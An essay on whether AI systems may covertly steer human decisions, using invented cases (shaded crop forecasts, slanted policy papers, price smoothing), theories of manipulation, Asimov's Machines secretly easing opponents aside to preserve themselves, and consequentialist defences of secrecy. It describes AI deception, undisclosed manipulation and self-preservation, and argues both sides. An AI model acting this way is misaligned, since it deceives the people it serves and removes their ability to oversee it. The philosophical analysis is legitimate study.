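# Covert Steering of Human Decisions by AI: Can Good Outcomes Justify It?

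## What is covert, incremental steering by an AI?

Covert, incremental steering means moving people's decisions toward a chosen outcome through many small influences they do not know about. Governments, advertisers and parents did this long before computers. It matters more now because AI systems supply much of the information people use to make decisions and can tailor it to each reader. Philosophers mostly discuss such influence as paternalism or manipulation. Paternalism is interfering with a person's own judgement for that person's good. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that works through a fault in the target's decision-making or an abuse of it. It is much less obvious how to judge a system that leaves its users or other people better off than one that tricks its users for its owner's profit.

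### Steering and nudging

Steering means influencing decisions, on purpose or by optimisation, so that a chosen outcome becomes more likely. The definition includes optimisation to cover machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications on a platform and keeps whichever ones increase a target behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. This process finds tricks that work without anyone having to think them up. Such an algorithm steers people, though philosophers disagree about whether it manipulates them.

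A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing options or much changing their cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea, and their standard example is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level. In *Invisible Influence* (2019), Susser asks what would follow if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who walked in. Websites and apps do this all the time, using data about each user to decide which options to show and how. Nudges need not be secret. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) sort them into four types by whether they engage automatic or reflective thinking and whether they are transparent to the person being nudged.

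Any list of options has an order, and the order will have some effect. Steering starts when the order is chosen for that effect. Some defenders of nudging see no reason to object to choosing an influence with care if some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, they point out, and a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is going to a job interview in a packed subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but it doesn't follow that he may deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

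### Three invented cases

None of the following systems exists. The cases and all their figures are invented.

**The farm case.** An advisory system sends yield forecasts to 10,000 farms in a dry region before planting. For one crop that needs a lot of water, it reports slightly less than its best estimate, such as 7.8 tonnes per hectare instead of 8.0. As a result, more farms switch to other crops. In version A, the switch raises the farmer's own income. In version B, it instead benefits other people by conserving an aquifer they use.

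For example, a trading system might keep grain prices steady by buying a little when the price dips and selling a little when it climbs. Every order is genuine. But growers deciding when to sell and millers deciding how much to store think the price reflects the combined opinion of many independent traders, although one program has been smoothing it.

For example, an AI assistant that drafts options papers for a ministry could order and word the options so that officials tend to choose a particular rule. It could, for instance, list that rule after a much harsher one, and describe its benefits concretely but the other options' benefits abstractly. Every sentence in the papers would be true, and the officials would still make the decision.

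In each case the system pursues a result that it rates as better, and nobody has told the people it influences that it is doing so. The methods differ considerably. The farm forecast is slightly false. The ministry paper is accurate but slanted, which makes it close to an ordinary nudge. The trading system communicates with nobody and instead changes the circumstances in which other people decide. An objection based on lying therefore applies to the farm case but may well not apply to the other two.

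### Four things that can be hidden

Covert means hidden from the person influenced. That person may not know four separate things: that they are being influenced, who is influencing them, by what method, and for what purpose. Small changes to the farm case show how these differ.

Suppose the advisory service publishes its whole policy, including its name, method and reasons, and discloses that it slightly alters the forecasts for only some farms, chosen at random. A farmer who has read the policy knows who alters the forecasts, how and why, but not whether his own was altered. The influence itself is therefore still hidden from him.

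Or suppose that growers receive unsigned leaflets that set out the full argument about the aquifer and urge them to stop growing the crop. The only thing the growers aren't told is who sent the leaflets.

If the service announces that it wants farms to stop growing the crop and will use its advice to bring that about, its method is still hidden, because the farmer expects arguments and does not think to doubt the numbers. Susser gives a similar real example, taken from research on the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber's app used to show drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact extra pay on offer in each area. In October 2015 the company removed the exact figures and kept the colours. Drivers could see that the map came from Uber and was meant to attract them, but they could easily miss that it now worked through a habit formed when the colours came with pay figures.

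Finally, only the aim may be hidden. The farmer may know that the service quotes low on the thirsty crop but assume that this is a safety margin to protect him, when the purpose is to save water for others. Susser gives a commercial example. When the fitness app Garmin Connect detected that a user had walked less than usual, it displayed a graph of the decline beside a list of healthy work habits, one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Users could see the suggestion and knew which app had made it, but they did not know that it was there to sell them something.

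Writers on manipulation focus on different items from this list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some require the target to be unaware of the influence or of how it works, while others require only that the influencer disguise the intention behind it. So two people who both condemn "hidden influence" may mean different things, and a disclosure that satisfies one may not address the other's complaint.

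An influence can also go unnoticed without anyone trying to hide it. Susser argues that people who are used to a tool stop noticing it, as a carpenter attends to the nail and forgets the hammer. A farmer who has opened the same forecast page every spring for ten years may no longer think of it as something someone designed.

Influence can be open to one party and covert toward another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook that the company behind ChatGPT publishes for its models, forbids an assistant to steer users to serve its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or by stressing or omitting particular viewpoints. It also bars the assistant from covertly pursuing goals without disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level", unless it has explicit instructions to do so. That level may be the developer who builds a product on the model rather than the person using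 the product. In one of the document's examples, a developer sets the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts this while noting that the user may not know of the setting. For the three cases, influence counts as covert if it is hidden from the person whose decision it affects. The shaded forecasts would therefore be covert even if the regional water authority knew about them, as long as the farmers did not.

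### Small steps

Steering is incremental when each influence is slight and many of them together produce the result. Suppose all 10,000 farms start out growing the thirsty crop. Each season, 4 percent of the farms still growing it would give it up if the forecasts were honest, and 5 percent if they were shaded. After ten seasons, about 6,650 farms would still grow it with honest forecasts, compared with about 5,990 with shaded ones, a difference of about 660.

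The shading raises each farmer's chance of leaving in any one season by one percentage point. About 500 farms leave in the first season, of which 400 would have left anyway, and nothing distinguishes the other 100. Even someone who knew everything about the system could tell a farmer who left only the probability that he had been steered out of the crop. The farmer couldn't detect the shading from his own fields either, because the weather changes the harvest by far more than 0.2 tonnes a hectare. Someone with the records of every farm over many years could find it, because honest errors would tend to cancel out, leaving the constant tilt.

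The steps may also affect the same people repeatedly. In the drafting case, the same few officials read one slanted paper after another, and their decisions from last year become the background to the next paper.

### "The Evitable Conflict"

Asimov (1950) imagined worldwide steering of this kind in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. In 2052, four vast computers called the Machines each direct the economy of one region of the Earth, and people follow their directions because it is the wisest course. War and famine have ended. The Machines count as robots, so they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm.

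Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed several problems. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden are falling short, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid off workers. None of this is serious in itself, but the Machines are not supposed to make mistakes. When Byerley asks the Machine to explain the steel discrepancy, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

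Byerley tours the regions and finds a pattern in who has suffered. Rama Vrasayana lost his iodine plant after the Machine permitted a more efficient competitor in the same city and failed to warn him. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, quit after a cave-in that the Machine traced to his calculations, though he protested that its answer had been different the first time. Both men belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and so do five directors of World Steel. Byerley concludes that the Society's members are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

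Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, tells him that he has it backwards. When an executive disobeys, the Machine gains more data and can bias its next answer just enough that his disobedience puts him on the best course. The errors are therefore deliberate. The Machines work for humanity as a whole, and nothing would harm humanity more than losing them, so they put preserving themselves first. They ease opponents out of positions where those people could do damage, while hurting them as little as possible. Vrasayana, for example, loses his factory and finds another job. The Machines keep the reason to themselves because knowing it might make people unhappy and hurt their pride, and because people who knew where the Machines were taking them would "fight change".

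All of this is Calvin's reconstruction, which she calls a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. No Machine confirms it. The story ends with Byerley finding the idea horrible and Calvin suggesting that it may be wonderful.

Everyone in Asimov's world knows that the Machines run the economy, so the influence and its source are public. The method is secret, because nobody suspects that the Machines tilt their answers for particular people, and the aim is secret too. The aim is also mixed. According to Calvin, the Machines protect themselves "for us", so benevolence and self-protection call for the same acts. An observer who saw only those acts could not tell whether the Machines were protecting humanity or their own position. The farm, grain and drafting cases leave out self-protection, which makes them cleaner tests of how much a good outcome can excuse.

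### Outcomes and pro tanto wrongs

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on the value of outcomes. In the farm case, a consequentialist asks whether everyone affected, taken together, ends up better off than under any alternative open to the system, including honest forecasts. The secrecy matters only through its effects, such as the farmers' loss of trust if they find out.

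Others hold that covert steering is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that something always counts against it, though other considerations can outweigh this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Irving, an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist, Tonya, into revealing where in a city she has hidden a bomb. Irving seems justified, but if manipulation is pro tanto wrong, something still counts against what he did, and he should have used a method without manipulation had one been available. The claim that manipulation is merely prima facie wrong is weaker, because the presumption against it may lapse in a case like Irving's and leave no objection at all.

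The disagreement arises in the farm case even when everyone agrees on the results. Suppose honest forecasts, sent with a plain explanation, would persuade as many farms to switch as shaded ones, and their other effects would be equally good. A consequentialist then has no reason to prefer the honest forecasts, but someone who thinks covert steering is pro tanto wrong does, even if she would have accepted shaded forecasts had honest ones failed.

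## Is steering people for their own good paternalism, manipulation or both?

Paternalism and manipulation often go together, but they are separate complaints that need different answers. Suppose a farmer learns that an advisory service has been deliberately skewing his forecasts. He might complain that the service had no right to decide what was good for him, which is a complaint about paternalism. He might also complain that it tricked him, which is a complaint about manipulation. The service could answer the first complaint by showing that it was trying to save water for his neighbours rather than to benefit him, but it would still have tricked him.

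### What makes an act paternalistic

An act is paternalistic only if it interferes with a person's judgement and is done for that person's good. A doctor who explains the options and lets the patient choose is acting for the patient's good but does not override the patient's judgement. A town that bans loud music after midnight overrides the judgement of people who want to play it, but does so for the sake of those trying to sleep.

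Philosophers call paternalism soft when it interferes only with choices that are not fully the person's own, for example because he is missing an important fact or is too drunk to think. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that an informed adult has made freely. John Stuart Mill gave the standard example of the soft kind in *On Liberty* (1859). An officer sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and, having no time to warn him, grabs him. The man wants to cross the river, not fall into it, so the officer has done what the man would want. If the man knew the bridge was unsafe and chose to risk it, holding him back would be hard paternalism.

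Paternalism about means accepts a person's goals and corrects how he pursues them, while paternalism about ends replaces his goals with others. In version A of the farm case, where switching pays the farmer more, the shaded forecast is paternalism about means if his goal is income. If he would rather earn less and keep growing the crop his parents grew, the same forecast is paternalism about ends. A service that sends the same shaded figure to 10,000 farms is probably doing both, and it can't tell which kind applies to which farmer unless it asks them.

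Paternalism about means can still be hard paternalism. A farmer who wants the highest income may have studied prices for weeks and still disagree with the service about which crop will earn the most. If the service sways the decision by slanting the forecast, it overrides the farmer's informed judgement about how to reach a goal they both accept.

Someone who accepts soft paternalism because it protects people from their own ignorance has no obvious reason to accept Version A, which adds to that ignorance. Suppose farmers expect too high a price for the thirsty crop because they go by last year's. If the service understates the crop's yield, they plant what they would have planted had they known the likely price, so the deception can look like soft paternalism. But Mill's officer grabs the man because there is no time to speak, whereas the service has all winter to tell farmers about prices.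 Instead, it gives them a second false belief to offset the first.

Version B is not paternalism, because only other people benefit. The service still overrides his judgement, but so does a town that bans loud music for the neighbours' sake. If he has a complaint, it is that the service used him for somebody else's benefit or deceived him.

The case is less clear if the farmers all draw on the aquifer themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that switching costs a farmer $300 a year and saves water worth 10 cents a year to each of the 10,000 farms. A farmer who switches alone loses $299.90 a year, but if everyone switches, each gains $1,000 in water and ends up $700 ahead. Steering any one farmer is therefore bad for him and good for the others, which is not paternalism, but steering all of them leaves each one better off, so the service can claim to be acting for every farmer's good.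 Whether it is then being paternalistic depends on what the farmers think. If they would gladly agree to limit the crop but can't trust one another to keep to the limit, the service is deceiving them but not overriding their judgement. If they have already considered and rejected a limit, the service is overriding their judgement, which makes the steering paternalistic.

Some writers use "soft paternalism" differently, to mean paternalism that works by gentle means. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, seems to use it this way. In a field study with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios, she examined whether people recognise when an AI assistant oversteps, and how they respond when it takes more or less initiative. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, even though they did not always see those actions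 as reducing their autonomy. So a felt loss of autonomy can't fully explain their resistance.

How much an assistant does on its own is separate from how much it hides. An assistant that skews a forecast to influence what a farmer plants would rank low on a scale of initiative, because the farmer still makes the decision and plants the crop himself, but it would be deceiving him. So the fact that people accept gentle help from an assistant is weak evidence that they would accept covert steering.

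### Accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is much harder to define. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes an ordinary morning full of it. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed. Your toothpaste contains an inert white pigment, added only to make you associate the toothpaste with cleanliness. On the stairs, you give your grouchy landlord a big smile to stay on his good side.

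According to Cohen, the most popular account holds that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. This account covers a surprising range of cases, but it also includes too much. People smile at a clerk to get better service or dress up for a job interview. These acts influence others without offering an argument, yet few people would call them manipulation. The farm case raises the opposite difficulty. The farmer may reason carefully and correctly from the faulty figure he receives, so the service hasn't bypassed his reasoning, and saying that it has subverted his reasoning stretches the word.

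In 2019, Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. This definition fits the farm case well. It also clearly separates manipulation from coercion, since a robber's threat works only if the victim knows about it.

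However, people often manipulate each other openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects several other cases. In one, taken from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. He keeps offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of drunkenness, without hiding his aim. Eventually she relapses and he gets the job. In another, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly what the marketers are doing and why, but she still starts to wonder whether she should have children after all.

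Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on our reactions to such cases. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. A car salesman who plays on a customer's pride would then be manipulating her only if she didn't notice, even though he behaves the same way in either case. Defining manipulation as an attempt at hidden influence would avoid this problem, but Klenk notes that Susser and his co-authors reject that definition. It also wouldn't cover the teenager, who isn't trying to hide anything. Belohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulators need only deceive people about their intentions, but this doesn't cover the teenager either, because his intentions are plain.

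Trickery accounts define manipulation by the mental states the manipulator tries to produce in the other person. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulating someone as trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less important to the decision. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in all three ways.

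Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whose standards determine what counts as a fault. Suppose the advisory service has overestimated the yield, and the shaded figure it gave the farmer, 7.8 tonnes, happens to be more accurate. The farmer's belief is then accurate by luck. The service has still manipulated him if manipulation means trying to instil what the influencer regards as a fault, but not if the fault has to be real. Nagging is also a problem for both versions of the view, because a parent can give in to a teenager without acquiring any false belief or misplaced feeling.

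Pressure accounts treat manipulation as pressure that is too weak to be coercion, so they easily count nagging as manipulation. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a physician who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but feels intimidated and takes it. These accounts don't cover pure tricks. Iago puts no pressure on Othello when he drops a handkerchief where it will make him suspicious. Most writers on manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Others define manipulation as trickery or pressure, which covers both kinds of case but doesn't explain why two such different things should share a name.

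In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to explain this by arguing that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Someone who falls for a trick adopts a faulty belief or feeling, and someone who gives in to manipulative pressure acts against their own better judgement. The nagged parent thinks the phone is a bad idea and buys it anyway. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Noggle concedes that it remains to be seen whether this claim about pressure will convince people. One reason for doubt is that a parent might calmly decide that a quiet week is worth the price of a phone. She has followed her better judgement and made no mistake, yet the teenager seems to have manipulated her. Noggle could answer that she simply bought something she wanted, but the teenager's nagging is the reason she had to buy a phone to get some quiet.

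Massimo Renzo starts instead from the reasons a person has for acting. On his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to those reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. In version A, the farmer has a good reason to switch crops, which is that he will earn more, but he switches because he believes a yield figure that the service has understated. Renzo can therefore count the shading as manipulation even though it led the farmer to the right crop.

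The encyclopedia points out that there are many kinds of reasons, so such accounts are hard to assess until we know which kind counts. In version B, for example, the farmer may have a moral reason to leave water for others and a financial reason not to. Another problem is that Renzo requires an intention to make someone fall short. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks don't pay her enough attention. The gifts look like a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan has no conscious intention of doing so.

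For Klenk, manipulation requires only a kind of carelessness. You manipulate someone if you aim to get them to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and you don't care whether that method shows them any reasons there may be for it. This covers the nagging teenager, the rival with the drinks and the advertisers who target Zaire, and it doesn't require the manipulator to want anyone to reason badly. But it also seems to cover the smile at the clerk, since the customer wants better service and doesn't care whether smiling shows the clerk a reason to provide it. Klenk can accept this because he uses the word without implying blame, and he suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children. But then calling a system manipulative doesn't imply that anything is wrong with it.

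Cohen concludes that no definition will work. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that clear cases have many of the typical features, unclear cases have fewer, and no set of features is both necessary and sufficient. His list includes exploiting a person's psychological vulnerabilities, not being transparent, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. He thinks that when we call something manipulation, we are picturing one person operating another like a machine. A single counterexample can't refute his account, since it allows for clear cases that lack almost any given feature. But for the same reason, people who disagree about a borderline case such as the smile can use his list to say how far it is from the clear cases, but not to settle whether it is manipulation.

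### The farm case under each account

To apply these accounts, we can first imagine that a human adviser prepares the forecasts, which sets aside the question of whether a machine has intentions. In one version, he reports a yield for the thirsty crop that is below his honest estimate of 8.0 tonnes. In the other, he reports the 8.0 tonnes but lists the thirsty crop last and puts the cost of pumping water ahead of the yields, because he expects that fewer farmers will then choose it.

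| Account | Is the shaded forecast manipulation? | Is reordering true figures manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes, unless farmers could easily discover its effect on them |
| Trickery | Yes | Only if he is trying to make farmers give something the wrong weight |
| Pressure | No | No |
| Induced mistake | Yes | Only if it works through a mistake |
| Interference with reasons | Yes | Only if he means farmers to respond worse to their reasons |
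| Careless influence | Yes | Yes, if he would have used any order that worked |
| Cluster concept | Yes, fairly clearly | Borderline |

The shaded forecast counts as manipulation on every account except the pressure account, and few people offer pressure as a complete definition. It would do little to excuse the adviser if he showed that he had only deceived the farmers, not manipulated them. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people debating this distinction risk arguing past each other because they don't agree on what either word means.

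Reordering true information is a harder test. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2014 study in which changing the ranking of the same 30 search results could shift people's voting preferences by more than 20 percent. But a large effect isn't necessarily a bad one. Suppose pumping costs have doubled and many farmers, out of habit, still look only at the yield. Putting the costs first helps them notice something important and decide better. It is hard to find any trickery, mistake or interference with their reasons in that. It may still be manipulation on the hidden influence account, because the farmers don't realise that the layout has changed their minds. On Klenk's account, it depends on why the adviser chose the layout. He wasn't careless about the farmers' reasons if he wanted them to see the costs, but he was if he tried twenty layouts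 and kept the one that changed the most farmers' decisions.

If pumping costs are trivial, however, putting them first draws attention to something that hardly matters, and the layout becomes a trick in Noggle's sense. Bermúdez and colleagues describe a real example. To discourage drivers from ending their shifts, Uber told them how close they were to an arbitrary target, with messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings". The message was not hidden and could be true. But it works by making stopping feel like a loss, even though $40 is just a round number with no bearing on whether another trip is worth the driver's time.

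Listing the thirsty crop last seems to be an attempt at trickery, though a slight one, because the adviser's plan works only if farmers overlook the bottom of the list. Some crop has to be last, but as with Jones on the subway, that doesn't excuse putting the thirsty one there on purpose.

The ministry papers don't meet this standard either. Listing a rule after a much harsher one makes it look moderate but gives no reason to adopt it. How manipulative the papers are might matter more than whether they pass some threshold. *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (Dowding and Oprea, 2024) sets two conditions that non-manipulative influence must meet, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, and proposes a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure the degree of manipulation.

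### Whose benefit, and by what method

Whether an act is paternalistic depends on why someone did it and for whose benefit, while whether it is manipulative depends on how it works. An act can therefore be paternalistic, manipulative, both or neither.

| | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Paternalistic** | An open seat-belt law | A covert health nudge |
| **Not paternalistic** | An open sales pitch | A covert commercial trick |

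A seat-belt law overrides the judgement of drivers who would rather not wear a belt, largely for their own safety, but does so through a published rule and a fine. A shopping app that quietly makes sweets harder to find for customers who buy a lot of them would be a covert health nudge. In an open sales pitch, a car salesman wants your money, you know it, and he tells you what is actually good about the car. The Garmin advertisement that appeared among tips for healthy working habits is a commercial trick.

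"Open" and "covert" are only a rough guide to the columns. A salesman who refuses to leave until you sign is acting openly, but on the pressure account he is manipulating you. On some accounts, the health nudge belongs in the left-hand column if it only helps customers act on a resolution they have already made.

Version A of the farm case belongs with the health nudge, and Version B belongs with the commercial trick. The bottom row covers any influence that benefits someone other than the person influenced, whether the motive is greed or the public good. Version B therefore fits there, though the grouping may seem unfair to a service that is trying to save an aquifer.

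So good intentions don't settle whether an act is manipulative. Suppose two advisers each take 0.2 tonnes off the same forecast. One is worried about the farmer's income, and the other gets a commission from a company that sells seed for a different crop. Either way, the farmer receives the same page, forms the same false belief and plants the same field. It would be odd to say that only one of the advisers had manipulated him. Klenk says explicitly that paternalistic policymakers who nudge people can be manipulators, because they care whether people have good reasons to do what the nudge encourages but not whether the nudge reveals those reasons.

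Some accounts of manipulation give some weight to the effect on the target. Anne Barnhill, who defends a version of the trickery view, says that the fault must be of a kind that is typically against the person's interests, or likely to be so in the circumstances. Giving a farmer a false yield figure still counts as manipulation, because wrong beliefs about yields are typically bad for farmers, even if this one isn't. Cohen's list includes unwanted effects, so a welcome result could make a case slightly less clear. Neither view gives much reason to deny that benevolent deception is manipulation.

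Paternalism and manipulation also call for different remedies. If the service publishes its honest estimates and the government then bans the water-intensive crop to raise farmers' incomes, the farmers are no longer tricked, but they are treated more paternalistically than before. If the service instead skews the forecasts only to save water, and not to improve farmers' lives, it is no longer being paternalistic but is still tricking them. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, treats manipulation, paternalistic coercion and lying as separate wrongs. Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes not wrong at all, though this is disputed.

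### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

So far a human adviser has been shading the forecasts. Now suppose that a company trains a forecasting system to increase the number of farms that switch crops, and through trial and error the system comes to give low forecasts because they lead more farms to switch. Nobody at the company decided to mislead anyone, and the system may have nothing like a human intention. The March 2026 revision of the encyclopedia entry gives four possible answers to the question of whether such systems manipulate people.

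The simplest view is that manipulation doesn't require intention or any other state of mind. If so, the system manipulates farmers just as a human adviser would. This fits the idea that manipulation is hidden influence, but it makes it hard to say which hidden influences aren't manipulation. A faded road sign that sends drivers the wrong way also has a hidden influence on them, but nobody thinks the sign manipulates them.

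One could instead say that manipulation requires intent, so systems like this don't manipulate. The farmer would then need another word for what happened to him, even though he received the same false figure and planted the same crop. According to the encyclopedia, many people will probably find both answers unappealing. It also describes two groups whose behavior is hard to reconcile with a strict intent requirement. Young children sometimes behave manipulatively before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require, and adults who manipulate out of habit sometimes do so without forming them.

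Jessica Pepp and colleagues offer a compromise, in which manipulation in the full sense requires intent but machines can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm similarly speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. This seems a reasonable way to talk, but it leaves open what matters to the farmer, whether he can object as strongly to the looser kind as to the full kind.

The remaining answer uses Klenk's idea of carelessness. Klenk describes the typical manipulator as someone who would have chosen the same method even if it did not reveal the other person's reasons. We can check whether this is true of a forecasting system by looking at what its training rewards. If it earns points only for farms that switch, a clear explanation and a false number score the same whenever they get the same number of farms to switch. The system will use explanations only as long as they get more farms to switch.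 If it also earned points when farmers could correctly explain why they had switched, using false numbers would lower its score.

Even Klenk's definition requires the manipulator to aim at a result, so someone who denies that software can aim at anything won't accept that the system itself manipulates. Klenk allows that a technology might count as an agent of manipulation or merely as a tool that people use to manipulate. The encyclopedia suggests a related way to place the responsibility with people, which is to call a system manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing users manipulatively. That works well for a company that rewarded switches and never checked how the system produced them. But if a company tested its system thoroughly and still missed the tilt in the forecasts, this view implies that there was no manipulation, even though the farmers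 were just as misled.

Paternalism raises a similar problem because it requires a motive, to act for someone's good, and a forecasting system may have none. The nearest equivalent is the goal its designers set. A system trained to raise farmers' incomes and one trained to protect the aquifer could issue identical shaded forecasts if the most profitable crop also needed the least water. Someone who discovered the shading would need to know what the system was trained to achieve to tell whether it was paternalistic.

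## What is the case for judging covert steering by its outcomes?

Someone can agree that the shaded forecasts trick the farmers and still think the service is right to send them. For a consequentialist, a trick is bad only if it leads to something bad. The argument for covert steering then has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An act is right if and only if no available alternative would have a better outcome.
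2. Steering people's decisions would have a better outcome than leaving them alone.
3. Open steering would achieve less than covert steering.
4. The costs of secrecy are smaller than the extra good it achieves.
5. Therefore, covert steering is right.

The conclusion follows as long as the steerer has no other options. The same reasoning also makes shading the forecasts required, not just permitted. If shading them has the best outcome, honest forecasts have a worse one, and the service would be wrong to send them.

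Premise 1 is a moral claim that no evidence about farms could confirm or refute. Premise 3 is factual. Premises 2 and 4 each combine a factual prediction with a moral judgement that one result is better than another. In *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, Pettit describes consequentialism as a generalisation of utilitarianism. Utilitarians judge acts by how much happiness they promote, while consequentialists allow that other things may be good too. So two consequentialists could agree on every fact about the farms and still disagree about the shading, if only one of them counts knowing the truth as good in itself.

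### Sidgwick and the acts that only secrecy makes right

The idea that secrecy can make an act right goes back to Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian. In a passage of *The Methods of Ethics* reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he asks when a utilitarian may make an exception to an ordinary moral rule. Some exceptions would do good in a community of enlightened utilitarians but harm in the actual one, because people who heard of them would respect the rule less. Whether to make such an exception therefore depends partly on who will find out, and Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to do in comparative secrecy "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world".

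He knew that most people reject this, and he thought it useful that they did. He wrote that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should "itself be kept comparatively secret". Philosophers call this view esoteric morality, meaning a morality under which some people should not know or accept its true principles.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick. Their paper, which also appeared in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), gives a case for each of his claims:

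- **Recommending privately what one wouldn't advocate openly.** Perhaps well-off people ought to give the poor everything they can spare. If telling everyone so would put most of them off, while asking for 10 percent of income would raise more money, a consequentialist should ask the public for 10 percent. She should still give more herself, and say so privately to a friend who could live up to it.
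- **Teaching one group what it would be wrong to teach another.** An officer trains a few specialists to break terrorists psychologically in order to prevent attacks. He orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely, because he can't trust them to use such methods only when necessary.
- **Doing in secret what would be wrong in public.** A soldier has deserted, and the penalty is life imprisonment. He begs for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trustworthy people know, so the general gives him duties behind the front and has the records destroyed. If every soldier with young children learned that he could desert unpunished, the army would suffer.
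- **Doing what one shouldn't recommend even in private.** A surgeon could kill a patient during a brain operation and use his organs to save four others, and nobody would ever suspect it.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that in the last case, exactly as described, the surgeon would be right to kill. They add that real surgeons never have such certainty, and that it is probably better to tell doctors, in private as well as in public, never to consider such a killing. Many readers will take this case as a reason to reject premise 1. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that the killing seems so unacceptable because it is one of the rare acts that are right only if kept perfectly secret.

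Secrecy works differently in the farm case. The general hides the pardon from other soldiers so that they won't follow the deserter's example, but the deserter knows about it. The forecasting service hides the shading from the farmers it wants to influence, because the false figure influences only those who believe it. A consequentialist won't think this difference matters in itself, but it means that every successful use of the method deceives someone.

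The donation case is closer, since asking for 10 percent is meant to change what the listener does. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Caplan prints an interview in which Singer agrees that this would be an example of esoteric morality, provided the lower figure raises more. But Singer also says he would admit the reason for the figure to anyone who challenged it. A forecasting service that did the same would publish 7.8 tonnes and give its honest estimate of 8.0 to any farmer who questioned the number. This would be much less covert than the farm case, and it might not work for long, because farmers talk to each other.

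### Why consequentialists usually have reason to be open

De Lazari-Radek and Singer don't think their argument justifies routine secrecy. They concede that consequentialists have strong reasons to favour openness in most circumstances, and they give five.

One reason for openness is that a society does better when people share a moral code and trust each other to keep it. Another is that open policies attract criticism. The philosopher Bernard Williams mocked Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer picture the administrators discussing how best to rule the local people. They can consult each other and the imperial government, but not the people they rule, and they easily persuade themselves that what suits the empire is best. A service that slants its forecasts cuts itself off from criticism in a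 similar way. If the replacement crop needs a harvester that few farmers own, farmers can't point this out because they don't know the service has a plan.

Elites are also dangerous in themselves, because their members come to feel superior and easily justify their privileges. Deception also hinders moral education. Each generation has to learn its morality more or less in public, and people who are deceived about the reasons for a policy get no practice in judging those reasons. For example, farmers who switch because of a false yield figure learn nothing about the aquifer.

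The remaining reason concerns what people want. Suppose you want your friends to be honest about your work, but they praise it falsely to spare your feelings, and you never find out. Sidgwick thought that only states of consciousness have ultimate value, so on his view the lie hasn't harmed you. Preference utilitarians, who think people's lives go better when their preferences are fulfilled, can say that it has. On this view, if most people strongly prefer not to be deceived by those they rely on, covert steering does some harm even when nobody discovers it.

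Defending secrecy can damage trust. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the 2010 paper as evidence that Singer's moderate public advice on giving hides a much more demanding view. The suspicion is natural, whether or not Caplan is right about Singer. If customers knew that a company accepted the argument for covert steering, they would have reason to doubt even its honest forecasts.

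### The farm case in figures

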